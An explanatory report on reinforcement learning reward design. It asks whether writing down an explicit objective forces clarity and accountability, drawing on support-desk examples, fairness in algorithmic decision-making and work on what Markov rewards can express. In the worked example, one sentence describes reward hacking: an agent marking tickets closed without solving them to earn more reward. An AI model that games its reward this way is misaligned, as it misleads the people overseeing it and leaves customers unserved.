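# Reinforcement learning and explicit objectives: whether writing down a reward forces clear measurement and accountability

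## What reinforcement learning asks a designer to write down

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a single number, its total reward. Engineers have used it to train programs that play Go, robots that walk, software that picks the next video and, more recently, the language models behind chatbots. In its pure form, the designer supplies a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what the system does or brings about, instead of showing the system what to do. Training then changes the system's behaviour in whatever way raises the expected total reward.

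A reward function has to specify how much of one goal to give up for another. Without one, a company can run for years on "good service" without anyone saying how many minutes of staff time a satisfied customer is worth, and a city can want its roads both safe and fast without deciding how much speed to give up for safety. Even if having to write a reward function makes people say clearly what they want, it doesn't follow that they will measure whether they got it, because a designer can be exact about a number that has little to do with what anyone wanted.

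### The training loop

Take an invented case. A company puts a software agent on its support desk, where customers' requests arrive as tickets. ("Agent" is the field's word for the system that acts and learns.) Training runs in a cycle:

1. The agent receives an observation, such as the text of a ticket and the customer's account history.
2. Its policy, the learned way of choosing actions, produces an action: ask a question, issue a refund, close the ticket, leave it alone.
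3. The desk changes in response. A customer replies, say, or a ticket closes, and the reward function turns what happened into a number.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions which led to high totals become more likely. This automatic change is the policy update, and no person takes part in it.

The cycle then repeats, often millions of times. A low reward in step 3 does not identify the rude reply or needless refund that caused it, so the algorithm has to find the cause by comparing many attempts.

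Researchers usually write this loop down as a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the possible actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a rule for choosing the starting state, the reward function, and a discount factor (defined below). "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that, once the current state and action are known, earlier history doesn't help predict the next state. That assumption can cause problems on a support desk. If a customer is writing about the same fault for the third time and the state holds only her latest message, the model treats her as if she were writing for the first time.

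The scheme extends fairly easily to conversation. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023) describe a dialogue agent by treating the conversation text as the state, the generated reply as the action and the user's answer as the world's response. The sources of reward include signals such as a thumbs-up. They acknowledge that language models are not strictly Markovian.

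What training tries to raise is the return, the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counted for less. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Since chance affects what happens, the algorithm works with the expected return, the average over all the ways a run could go under a given policy.

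The discount factor, γ, keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no natural end. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that practitioners often use one even where tasks do end, and there it mostly determines how much later rewards count in training. If each step is a minute, a reward an hour away keeps about 55 per cent of its weight with γ at 0.99, but about 0.2 per cent with γ at 0.9. Even at 0.99, a customer's return the next day because the repair did not hold counts for less than a millionth of what it would count now. Someone who sets γ as an engineering detail may therefore make tomorrow's complaints almost worthless in training without anyone at the company having decided that they should be.

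### The choices a reward forces

To write a reward function for a real task, a designer must decide which outcomes to count and which to leave out, how to measure each one, how much weight to give it relative to the others, and what time period to consider.

A reward function for driving may have to cover many outcomes. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) list progress to the destination, time on the road, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience, and effects on everybody outside the car, including through pollution and climate change. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and nearby residents all have a stake in these outcomes, and Knox and colleagues point out that how much weight each group should get may differ between vehicles, and even for the same car in different regions. They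 also looked for research on how to tell whether one reward function serves a given set of stakeholders better than another, and found none. In practice, designers seem to train a policy, watch it, and adjust the reward if they dislike what they see.

Much of the later argument depends on the difference between an intended outcome and a proxy. The intended outcome is what the people responsible want to happen, whether or not anyone can measure it. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for it. The support desk exists to solve customers' problems, but the company's software cannot detect whether a problem has been solved. It does record when a ticket's status changes to "closed", so the closed ticket becomes the proxy. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a white paper on public policy for reinforcement learning systems, makes the same point about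 social media, where time on site is easy to record but is presumably not what Twitter's users wanted. Interconnects' *Clarifying RL* recommends treating every reward function as a slightly inaccurate description of the behaviour its designer had in mind. That seems a sensible default, although the inaccuracy may be more than slight.

The designer then has to combine the measurements into one number, the objective, by giving each a weight. Small changes to the objective produce visibly different systems. The *Reward Reports* paper observes that the same traffic model will send drivers down different roads depending on whether the objective is arrival time or fuel. Similarly, a feed that promotes posts likely to draw "likes" has a very different effect from one that promotes posts likely to draw long comments. In both examples, the systems can predict equally well and differ only in their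 objectives.

Besides choosing the discount factor, the designer sets the time horizon by deciding when an attempt ends and how long each step lasts. These decisions easily go unrecorded. Knox and colleagues offer eight sanity checks for reward functions. Under one of them, a published description that omits the discount factor, stopping rule or step length is a warning that the designers may not have thought the problem through.

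Anything a designer leaves out of the reward has a weight of zero. If the reward for the support desk contains nothing about courtesy or customers' private data, training will give up any amount of either for a small gain in closed tickets. An omission can be deliberate, though I suspect it is more often an oversight. The reward function can't show which, because the formula is the same whether its author considered courtesy and dropped it or never thought of it.

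None of these choices is purely technical, and the white paper says that specifying a reward "often amounts to a decision of public policy".

### Labels, rewards and later checks

In supervised learning, the more familiar kind of machine learning, the designer instead supplies examples paired with the right answers, called labels, and the system learns to reproduce the pattern. A supervised support agent would learn from past tickets paired with the replies that good staff wrote. Those staff need not be able to say what made their replies good, because their standards are implicit in the examples.

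In reinforcement learning, the designer does not need to know the right reply to any ticket, but does need a standard for scoring whatever replies the system produces, which may include some that no employee would have thought of. According to the white paper, the main risks of ordinary machine learning lie in a model's outputs, while those of reinforcement learning start with the specification of the task, so somebody has to examine the design before the system runs.

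Supervised learning and reinforcement learning overlap. *Reward Reports* treats supervised learning as a special case in which the horizon is one step and the reward is accuracy. Even then, a person has to decide which answers count as accurate. A supervised system also starts to resemble the loop described above if its owners keep retraining it on data from its own use. For this report's question, the important difference is that writing a reward function requires a designer to state the standard, which they can leave unstated when they use labels.

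The reward is different from the score people later use to judge the system. *MLREF* (2026), a paper on having language models write reward functions, defines a reward design problem as an environment, a set of candidate reward functions, a training algorithm, and a fitness function that scores how well the trained policy performs the task. The algorithm uses only the reward. The designer trains a policy on each candidate and keeps the reward whose policy scores best on fitness. *MLREF* also says that the choice of reward "entirely determines" the learned behaviour, but this is true only if the environment and the algorithm are held fixed.

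Sometimes a designer should train on the second number directly, and Knox and colleagues recommend that the true reward match the main evaluation metric wherever possible. But the measures people trust most tend to arrive late and rarely. A survey answer comes in days after the ticket closed, if at all, and a system that gets a signal from one attempt in a hundred learns slowly. So designers add small rewards for behaviour that usually goes with success, a practice called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and judged that 13 of them used it, with rewards such as those for keeping to the centre of the lane, or penalties such as those for changing lanes. A penalty on lane changes would discourage a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. Following two standard textbooks, Knox and colleagues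 advise designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them", and to report the true return and the shaped return separately.

Reinforcement learning requires a reward but not a fitness function. A company can train its support agent with a reward for closed tickets and watch the return climb without ever asking a customer whether the problem went away. The method forces the designer to measure something, but it doesn't require anyone to check that measurement against the intended outcome.

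### The assumption behind the single number

Reinforcement learning rests on the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. It holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) says that the field often presupposes this, much as computer science presupposes the standard definition of computation. The hypothesis's defenders accept that people care about more than one thing. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), which argues against them, quotes their claim that one number can represent "weighted combinations of objectives" as well as trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what "goals and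 purposes" means. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out the conditions that a set of preferences must meet for it to hold. It also distinguishes goals that belong to the learning agent from goals that belong to a designer who wants the agent to pursue them. The support desk is an example of the second case.

### A worked example

Suppose the company writes a reward of 1 for each ticket closed, minus 0.05 for each minute the agent spends on it. This form is ordinary, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives a similar rule for managing energy use: a fixed reward for finishing a task, minus the energy consumed times a coefficient.

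Suppose also that ten minutes of honest work closes 80 per cent of tickets. Leaving discounting aside, the expected reward per ticket is

0.8 × 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

A ticket that the agent never touches earns 0 and costs 0. Working beats ignoring, and training will favour work.

Now a manager decides that the desk is too slow and doubles the time penalty to 0.10 a minute. The same honest work brings in

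0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2.

Leaving tickets untouched still earns 0, so it is now the better of these two policies. The manager wanted faster service but wrote a reward that favors ignoring customers, and the algorithm is working correctly if it learns to ignore them.

The switch comes at a penalty of 0.08, where work and neglect both earn 0. Honest work takes 12.5 minutes per ticket closed (10 divided by 0.8). A penalty of 0.05 values a closed ticket at 20 minutes of work, and a penalty of 0.10 values it at 10. Perhaps nobody at the company ever had a view on which figure is right, but any penalty the designer sets implies one. Measuring the desk could not have supplied the figure, because it is a judgement about what matters.

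Other parts of the specification can change the result just as easily. With the original penalty of 0.05, a discount factor of 0.9 per minute, and the reward for closing arriving in the tenth minute, the return on honest work falls from 0.3 to about −0.02, and neglect again has the higher return. If the penalty instead applies for every minute the customer waits, whether or not the agent is working, an untouched ticket keeps losing reward.

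The calculation also assumes that the agent solves tickets honestly rather than exploiting the reward, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent that marks a ticket closed after one minute without solving anything would earn 0.95, more than three times the return on real work.

People who study reward functions draw five lessons from cases like this. Some consider writing down the 20 minutes a gain, because the trade-off already existed and a colleague can now read it and object. Critics of the single number answer that some goals can't be expressed in it, whatever weight they are given. Others accept the number but distrust the measurement, because a proxy tends to diverge from the intended outcome once a system trains on it. A fourth group would stop writing rewards by hand and have the system learn them from people's judgements. A fifth thinks accountability matters more than the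 formula, because a policy update changes what the agent does next, but a person or an institution still has to explain to the customer why nobody answered and bear the consequences.

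## The case that writing an objective down forces clarity

The support desk's time penalty gave colleagues a figure to object to, and computer scientists, economists and lawyers have made a general argument from such cases. Most of them were thinking of programs that score people, such as job applicants or defendants, rather than systems that learn by trial and error. Writing a reward requires more of its author than writing a score does, so their argument needs some adjusting before it applies to rewards.

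### From a vague standard to a stated choice

Institutions often describe their decisions in words that hardly anyone could object to. A social worker must act in the "best interests of the child", and an employer wants the "most qualified applicant". In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2020) point out that a program cannot run on such phrases. Somebody has to choose its inputs, objective, constraints and assumptions, and which applicant ranks first depends on those choices.

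Critics often object that computing requires explicit specifications, which reduce the circumstances of a case to numbers. Abebe and colleagues agree, but see a political opportunity in the requirement. Officials were already deciding what makes a good employee or a risky defendant, but case by case and often out of sight. Once a designer has to write the definition down, it is easier to campaign against than the habits of many caseworkers, because people can ask why the program predicts one outcome and not another, or how much risk counts as "high".

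At an American bail hearing, the legally relevant risk is that the accused will flee or violently hurt someone before trial. The statistical tools that courts use to estimate risk may forecast something broader, such as the chance of missing an appointment related to the case. Many people miss court dates because they have no transport or got the time wrong, and a tool that groups them with fugitives makes them look more dangerous than they are. Because the forecast has a stated target, critics can say exactly where it departs from the law. By the time Abebe and colleagues wrote, more than a hundred civil rights organisations had opposed the tools in their current form or raised serious concerns about them. Some activists wanted new data, such as evidence of the accused's community support. Other advocates doubted that any workable version would be good enough to use.

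Writing an objective down can also expose an unnoticed disagreement. Suppose an agency can afford to help one of two households through a sudden loss of income. Household A has a 90 per cent chance of falling into hardship, which a subsidy would cut to 80 per cent. Household B has a 50 per cent chance, which a subsidy would cut to 10 per cent. If the agency wants as few households as possible in hardship, it should pay B, because the expected number would be 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, compared with 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 if it paid A. If it wants to protect whichever household is worst off, it should pay A, because the highest remaining risk would be 80 per cent instead of 90 per cent.

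These figures are invented, but Abebe and colleagues report the same reversal from research on income shocks, where in some instances the two objectives ranked households in exactly opposite orders. Two officials who both believe in "protecting families from income shocks" could work together for years without discovering that they disagree, but they would find out fairly quickly if they had to give a program its objective.

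### Questioning a person and questioning a program

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea to the legal problem of proving that an employer, lender or court has discriminated. A rejected applicant who sues has to establish what rule the employer used and why, but the employer may lie about it or may not know. In experiments the paper cites, people were less likely to help a stranger when others were present, yet afterwards they denied that the others had made any difference, however they were asked. A manager can likewise be sincerely wrong about why he passed over a candidate.

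Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish two algorithms in automated screening. The screener gives each applicant a score. The trainer produces the screener by searching past data for the rule that best predicts a chosen outcome. They concede that nobody can tell what a screener will do by reading its code. But a court can examine the outcome people chose for the trainer to predict, the information about applicants they gave it and the past cases it learned from. The court can also change one fact about an applicant and run the screener again to see whether the score changes, a test it cannot run on a human manager.

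The choice of outcome is the nearest thing here to a reward. A police chief can tell a recruiter to look for "good workers", but whoever builds the training algorithm has to pick something in the records of past officers. If they pick arrests, the algorithm will rank people who are good at making arrests above those who are good at earning a neighbourhood's trust, and the department will fill up with the first group. A dishonest choice also becomes easier to catch. Suppose a firm picks punctuality because it expects this to keep out a group it doesn't want. If asked, the firm will say it values punctuality most, but years of its performance reviews and promotions may show that it never cared about punctuality before.

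The same method quantifies trade-offs. A university that wants both high first-year grades and a racially diverse intake can calculate how far predicted grades would fall, if at all, at each level of diversity. The admissions committee still has to judge whether the diversity is worth any drop in grades, but it can no longer avoid the question by saying that it cares about both.

This argument is about what proof could look like. Kleinberg and colleagues support it with invented cases, four in which people decide and four matching ones in which a program decides, rather than a record of lawsuits. They are suitably careful in saying that proving discrimination will be easier, or at least should be and can be made so.

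### What Coglianese claims for public agencies

Legislation sets some of the vaguest goals. In *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, the legal scholar Coglianese discusses the rule that Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" when it delegates decisions to it. The Supreme Court has accepted "public interest, convenience, and necessity" as such a principle. Coglianese observes that no machine-learning system could operate on that phrase, because it needs its objective in mathematical form. He adds that a program optimises whatever its operators define and has no private interests, so it may carry out its task more accountably than an official would. This holds only if the operators answer to the public and have not defined the objective to suit themselves.

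Coglianese treats a clear and precise goal as a precondition for an agency's use of machine learning, rather than a result of using it. An agency that only wants to judge benefit claims as accurately as possible can meet this condition by minimizing error. An agency that also wants to be fair to racial minorities may not be able to. Fairness could mean awarding benefits in proportion to each group's share of the population, or its share of applicants, or it could mean wrongly refusing each group at the same rate. Even after choosing one of these definitions, the agency may find no guidance in the statute, and no public consensus, on how much accuracy to give up for it.

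Abebe and colleagues argue that having to state an objective can start a useful debate. Coglianese argues that an agency that has not settled what its objective should be is not ready for the tool. These views are compatible, but Coglianese's draws attention to the risk that an agency will go ahead anyway and end up with a precise objective that nobody agreed on.

His example of a precise goal going wrong comes from outside machine learning. American regulators set performance standards for packages of drugs and household chemicals to stop children from opening them. Many adults couldn't open them easily either, and left them open once they had managed it. The regulators then redefined the objective. The original standard was clear about children, but that clarity didn't reveal that it had left out adults, which people discovered from the bottles left open.

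### A health-care target that was clear and wrong

A study of hospital software provides the best evidence for this argument and some of the best evidence of its limits. American health systems run programmes that offer extra care to patients with complex needs. Places are scarce, so hospitals use commercial software to decide whom to consider. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. SCAN Health Plan's slides on the study, *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, put the software's reach at 70 million patients a year in the United States. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest need, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

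Obermeyer and colleagues reasoned that, if the score measures need, two patients with the same score should be about equally ill, whatever their race. They compared the health of Black and white patients with equal scores, using separate information such as the number of active chronic conditions. The Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness, and according to the slides there was a gap at every level of the score. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

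The software did its assigned task. It predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, according to a later study of the same problem, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*. But Black patients had less access to care, so hospitals and insurers spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. An accurate forecast of spending therefore made them look healthier than they were.

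According to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Obermeyer and colleagues showed that predicting a more direct measure of medical need, instead of spending, improved both accuracy and equity. The 46.5 per cent figure is what removing the whole disparity would achieve, not the result of this change. The later study compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as targets. It reports that records from 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of those available, were enough for its method to identify the least biased target. Checking a target may therefore take fairly little data, provided that somebody has recorded an alternative to compare it with.

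The case may not generalise far. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the findings concern one algorithm at one academic medical centre. Need is also a stand-in for benefit, since someone can be very ill and gain little from extra visits. Lecture slides on the study from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the programme's purpose as finding the patients who will benefit from it, and list as a key assumption that those in greatest need will benefit most.

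The error was the choice of target, and the researchers could find it because the target was written down. Once they knew that the software predicted cost, they could ask for which patients cost did not reflect need. A panel of doctors choosing "the neediest patients" might have had the same bias, but without a stated target for anyone to test. This much supports Kleinberg and colleagues. But the software was already in wide use when the researchers made their comparison, so stating the target had evidently not been enough to prevent the mistake. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional test of validity would also have missed it, approving cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity. The researchers found the error by measuring illness, which nobody had to do to build or sell the product.

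### What a reward adds to a prediction target

The hospital software was a prediction system, not reinforcement learning. It produced a score, and people decided how many patients to enrol and what to offer them. It had no policy that changed in response to the results. The lesson about proxies still applies to reinforcement learning. Someone who writes a reward can find out how good a proxy is only by measuring the intended outcome some other way.

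The stakes are different, though, when a system chooses treatments rather than forecasting spending. A forecast of low spending for an undertreated patient may lead a hospital to overlook her. If the system choosing her treatment is rewarded for low spending, training will favour withholding care wherever that is cheapest.

A reward also has to specify more than a prediction target does. A hospital can forecast a single quantity, such as next year's cost, without deciding what else matters. But if it trains a system to choose between a nurse's visit, a phone call and doing nothing, the reward must rank the possible results. Someone has to say how many hours of nursing one avoided day in hospital is worth, and whether to count the patient's wish to be left alone.

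The ranking also extends over time. Suppose one plan of care prevents two days in hospital this month, and another prevents five days a year from now. With a discount factor of 0.9 a month, the five later days count as 5 × 0.9¹² ≈ 1.4, so the first plan ranks higher. At 0.95 they count as about 2.7, and the second plan ranks higher. The order changes at roughly 0.93. A hospital's budget already puts some patients' future needs ahead of others' present needs, usually without anybody stating the rate, whereas the reward function includes it.

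If Abebe and colleagues are right about prediction targets, their argument should be stronger for rewards, because specifying a reward means writing down more of the disputed choices. But those choices are also harder for readers to recognise. Most people can see what is at issue when a program predicts cost instead of illness, but far fewer would recognise the difference between 0.90 and 0.95 as a decision about which patients come first.

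### What vagueness is good for

A precise objective exposes some choices that people had reason to leave unsettled. Abebe and colleagues themselves call vagueness a "double-edged sword". A caseworker applying a loose standard can give weight to a grandmother who lives next door, even if no form has a field for her. Legislators also write broad laws because no majority of them could agree on anything more specific. Coglianese uses the term "incompletely theorized agreements" for cases where people settle on something "reasonable" without resolving the underlying trade-offs, borrowing it from Cass Sunstein, who also co-wrote *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*.

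Defenders of explicit objectives can reply that a vague law leaves the choice to whoever handles the case, often someone under less scrutiny and with more room for personal bias. That seems right for decisions that an office makes thousands of times, such as screening applications, and Kleinberg and colleagues confine their proposal to such decisions. The reply is weaker where a legislature left a question open because it was divided. Whoever writes the objective then settles, and may not realise they are settling, a question that elected representatives did not.

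Abebe and colleagues add that a formula can leave out values that are hard to quantify, and that designers tend to use the data they already have because gathering better data costs money. People who care most about the omitted values may reasonably object to using a program at all, however openly its designers wrote the objective. The form of the data can also narrow the question. For example, an employer who scores each applicant separately cannot see how well they would work together.

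### Who writes the objective, and who can read it

The case for clarity depends on people having a chance to argue over the objective. When a government buys its software, they may never get one. As Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) explain in *Procurement as Policy*, public purchasing rules exist to secure good prices, fair bidding and competition. Generally, only a losing bidder can challenge a contract, and American law largely exempts purchasing from the procedures agencies must follow when making public policy. The vendor's engineers choose what the system optimises, and the agency acquires that choice with the product.

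One of their examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Wisconsin judges consulted it in sentencing, although the state's highest court forbids them to treat gender as a factor. A defendant named Loomis challenged its use in that court, but the courts never managed to establish how the software took gender into account. Mulligan and Bamberger also found no evidence that the state had deliberated about this. According to Coglianese, the court held that the company could keep the software's design secret and that Loomis needed only to be able to check the personal information that went into it.

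Mulligan and Bamberger also report a survey by the legal scholars Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent public-records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction supplied its algorithm and details of how it was developed. Most of the government bodies had no record of what problem the program was supposed to solve or how anyone would measure success. Staff may have known more than their agencies had recorded or were willing to release. Even so, the result counts against the claim that algorithms force institutions to be clear. They force the person who writes the objective to be specific, but in these cases that person worked outside the agency.

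Decisions that nobody examines in this way can do damage. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture disqualified several groceries that served Muslim East African families, relying on a system that looked for fraud in food-stamp transactions. The system had flagged large purchases minutes apart and totals in round dollars. A reporter found ordinary explanations. Women often shopped together, families without transport bought a month's halal meat in one trip, and customers ordered meat by the dollar instead of by the pound. Someone had made a policy choice by deciding that fraud would look the same in every community, but the agency had treated the system as a piece of equipment.

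Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat such design choices as policymaking, with expert advice, stated reasons and public participation. They also propose "contestable design", in which a system shows its staff the settings that embody value judgements and lets them intervene. Private companies face no such expectation. If the support-desk company never publishes its reward function, the figure of 20 minutes per ticket makes the objective clearer to the company, but a waiting customer cannot dispute it. Coglianese notes that secrecy is sometimes justified, because businesses can learn to avoid inspection if an agency reveals how it chooses which ones to inspect. Vendors simply want to protect a product they sell.

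Proponents of explicit objectives do not claim that clarity follows automatically. Abebe and colleagues say that having to make a choice does not guarantee that it will be made transparently or inclusively. Kleinberg and colleagues write that the benefits "do not happen automatically". They want rules that require firms to store an algorithm's training data and other components and make them available for examination, and they warn that without safeguards discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now.

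The proposal also covers only systems whose training algorithm, screening algorithm and data are stored unchanged. It excludes search engines and online advertising, which retrain so often that their owners may keep no record of their state at a given moment. A reinforcement learning system that keeps learning in use has the same problem. The company may have a short, readable reward function on file and still be unable to reconstruct the version of the agent that ignored a particular customer in March.

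## The case that some goals do not fit a single reward

The argument that writing an objective down forces clarity assumes that people can write down the objective they have. A critic can accept everything Abebe, Kleinberg and Coglianese claim about the value of stating choices explicitly and still object that some clear aims cannot be expressed as a reward function. Much of the recent debate responds to an unusually strong claim in favor of reward.

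### "Reward is enough"

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities, such as perception, language and social skill, can all be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. All four authors worked at the AI company DeepMind, and one of them, Sutton, had put forward the reward hypothesis. One of their examples is a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. To earn that reward, it has to tell dirty utensils from clean ones, handle them, remember where they are, predict mess from conversation and persuade small children to make less mess. Nobody needs to design a separate goal for each ability. As evidence they point to AlphaZero, a program that received a reward of 0 until the end of a game of Go and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From that it learned openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier researchers had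 treated as separate problems.

"Reward is enough" also suggests that the choice of reward may matter little for whether intelligence appears. In a world as complex as ours, a system that earned +1 for each round pebble it collected might have to understand tides, recruit helpers and build a company to collect pebbles. But if almost any reward would produce intelligence, a badly chosen one would produce an intelligent system working towards the wrong goal.

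*Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) makes roughly this objection. A robot rewarded for keeping the kitchen clean could do so by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. To prevent that, the designer has to add rules about what the robot must never do, and check them again when a new pet or child joins the household. Glukhov accepts that someone could write such rules into the reward, but argues that the knowledge would then come from that person and not from maximisation. This is a good point about design, but it doesn't quite refute the hypothesis that reward is enough, since a robot able to do such damage would need a fair amount of perception and planning.

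Silver and colleagues distinguish their hypothesis from the older reward hypothesis in a footnote. Theirs concerns the abilities that arise when a system pursues some reward. The older one, which a designer relies on, is that rewards can represent every goal.

### Three ways to state a task

To find out whether a reward captures a goal, one first needs a way to state the goal without using a reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who knows what she wants, and a learning agent, Bob, who will maximise whatever reward she gives him. Alice can state her task in any of three forms:

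- **A set of acceptable policies.** In the standard version, every policy in the set must earn the same, highest return, and every other policy must earn less.
- **An ordering of policies.** Alice might call some policies great, some good and some unacceptable, and leave the rest unranked.
- **An ordering of trajectories**, meaning particular runs of states and actions. One example is to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or else reach a halfway point in under twenty.

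The orderings can capture distinctions that a goal alone leaves out. For example, the goal "reach the exit" does not specify whether walking into a fire is worse than standing still.

Alice's reward must be Markov, meaning it depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Abel and colleagues proved that each of the three forms includes tasks that no such reward can express.

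They also give a method for finding a reward when one exists. In a known environment, a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards for each combination of state and action, where the weight is how often the policy reaches that combination, with later visits counting less. Alice's requirements therefore become linear equations and inequalities, in which one policy's sum must equal another's or exceed it by some margin. Linear programming, a standard technique for such problems, either finds rewards that meet all the requirements or shows that none exist. When Alice specifies a set of acceptable policies, they need to be compared only with policies that differ from one of them in a single state, which keeps the calculation manageable.

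The method requires Alice to know exactly which environment Bob will face, because a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. She must also know which policies she accepts, and an environment with only 20 states and three actions in each allows about 3.5 billion policies. If she can supply all this, she already has a clear statement of her goal before she writes a reward.

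### A task that no reward expresses

A small case shows where the obstacle lies. Suppose a customer of the support desk writes by email, then by chat, then by email again, whatever the agent does. The agent can reply formally or informally. The company has no preference between the two styles but wants the agent to use the same one in both channels. (The example in the paper is the mirror image, in which the agent must take each action in exactly one of two states. The algebra is the same.)

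There are four policies. Call them FF, II, FI and IF, with the email style first. Let e_F and e_I be the rewards for a formal and an informal email, and c_F and c_I the rewards for a formal and an informal chat reply. Let E be the total discounted weight of the email steps, 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …, and C the weight of the chat steps, γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …. Because the channels alternate regardless, E and C are the same for every policy. The returns are

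FF = E·e_F + C·c_F

II = E·e_I + C·c_I

FI = E·e_F + C·c_I

IF = E·e_I + C·c_F.

Adding the first two gives E(e_F + e_I) + C(c_F + c_I). Adding the last two gives exactly the same, so

FF + II = FI + IF.

Suppose some reward makes both consistent policies optimal, each with return V. The returns of the two inconsistent policies then also add up to 2V. Neither return can exceed V, the maximum, so both must equal V, which makes the inconsistent policies optimal too.

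Letting FF and II have different returns, as long as both are higher than those of FI and IF, also fails, because two larger numbers cannot have the same sum as two smaller ones. Changing the discount factor does not help either, because it only alters E and C, which cancel.

Abel and colleagues tested how often such failures occur by drawing random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and fewer sets had one as the acceptable policies became less alike. The sets didn't represent goals anyone had chosen, so the experiment is only weak evidence of how often a working designer will meet the problem. But people commonly want consistency. For example, a benefits office has a goal with the same structure if it may adopt either of two readings of a rule but must apply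 the same one to everyone.

### What the repair costs

The company can solve this problem by including the style of the last reply in the state, as in "chat, last reply formal". The reward can then be 1 for a reply that matches the last one and 0 otherwise. Either consistent policy earns γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which is 9 when γ is 0.9, while FI and IF earn nothing. Defenders of a single reward can fairly say that the goal always fit one and that the problem was how the state was described.

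Remembering the style of one previous reply doubles the number of situations the agent must learn about, which is manageable. Remembering the last ten multiplies it by 1,024, and the last twenty by more than a million. This growth is one reason Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on the whole history are a reasonable target for learning. A designer rarely needs the whole history and can often use a short summary, but someone has to know before training which summary the goal requires. For example, a company that never thought about consistency will not record the style of its replies.

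The repair also makes the objective harder to read. Someone who reads "1 for a match" in the reward function must check what the state records to learn whether the agent has to match its last reply to this customer or its last reply to anyone. On a real desk, adding more of the past to the state also means keeping more data about customers.

### The axioms behind a reward

Bowling and colleagues give a general condition for when a reward can capture a person's preferences. They consider preferences over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles among histories. Some Markov reward, added up over time, ranks all of these in the same order as the person does if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

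**Completeness** requires judging, for every pair of prospects, either that one is better or that the two are equally good. Judging two options equally good is different from being unable to compare them. A hospital board that is indifferent between two plans should choose whichever becomes slightly cheaper, but if it cannot compare a patient's independence with her safety, a small saving does not help it decide. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues point out that a reward can encode only goals that rule out such incomparability, and they cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that may have no common measure, such as happiness and justice.

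This complicates the argument that a reward brings clarity by making someone state a trade-off. Sometimes the trade-off already existed and nobody had voiced it. But if the board had no view, somebody made up the number in the formula to get the program running, and it looks the same as a number the board had debated for a month.

**Transitivity** requires anyone who ranks A above B and B above C to rank A above C. Bowling and colleagues regard this as fairly uncontroversial, and it is for one person, but a committee that votes can easily violate it. Suppose three members rank plans A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The committee therefore has no consistent ranking to put into a reward, even though each member does.

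**Independence** is harder to swallow. If someone prefers an apple to a banana, they must also prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate, however the coin is weighted. The Allais paradox, named after the economist Maurice Allais, is a pair of choices in which many people do otherwise. Offered either $1 million for certain or a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, they take the certain million. Offered either an 11 per cent chance of $1 million or a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, they take the chance of $5 million. Write u(x) for the value of x million dollars. The first choice implies

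0.11·u(1) > 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0),

and the second implies the reverse. No assignment of values produces both choices. Some people see a mistake here, and others a reasonable reluctance to give up a certainty. A designer who writes a reward has sided with the first group, probably without knowing it.

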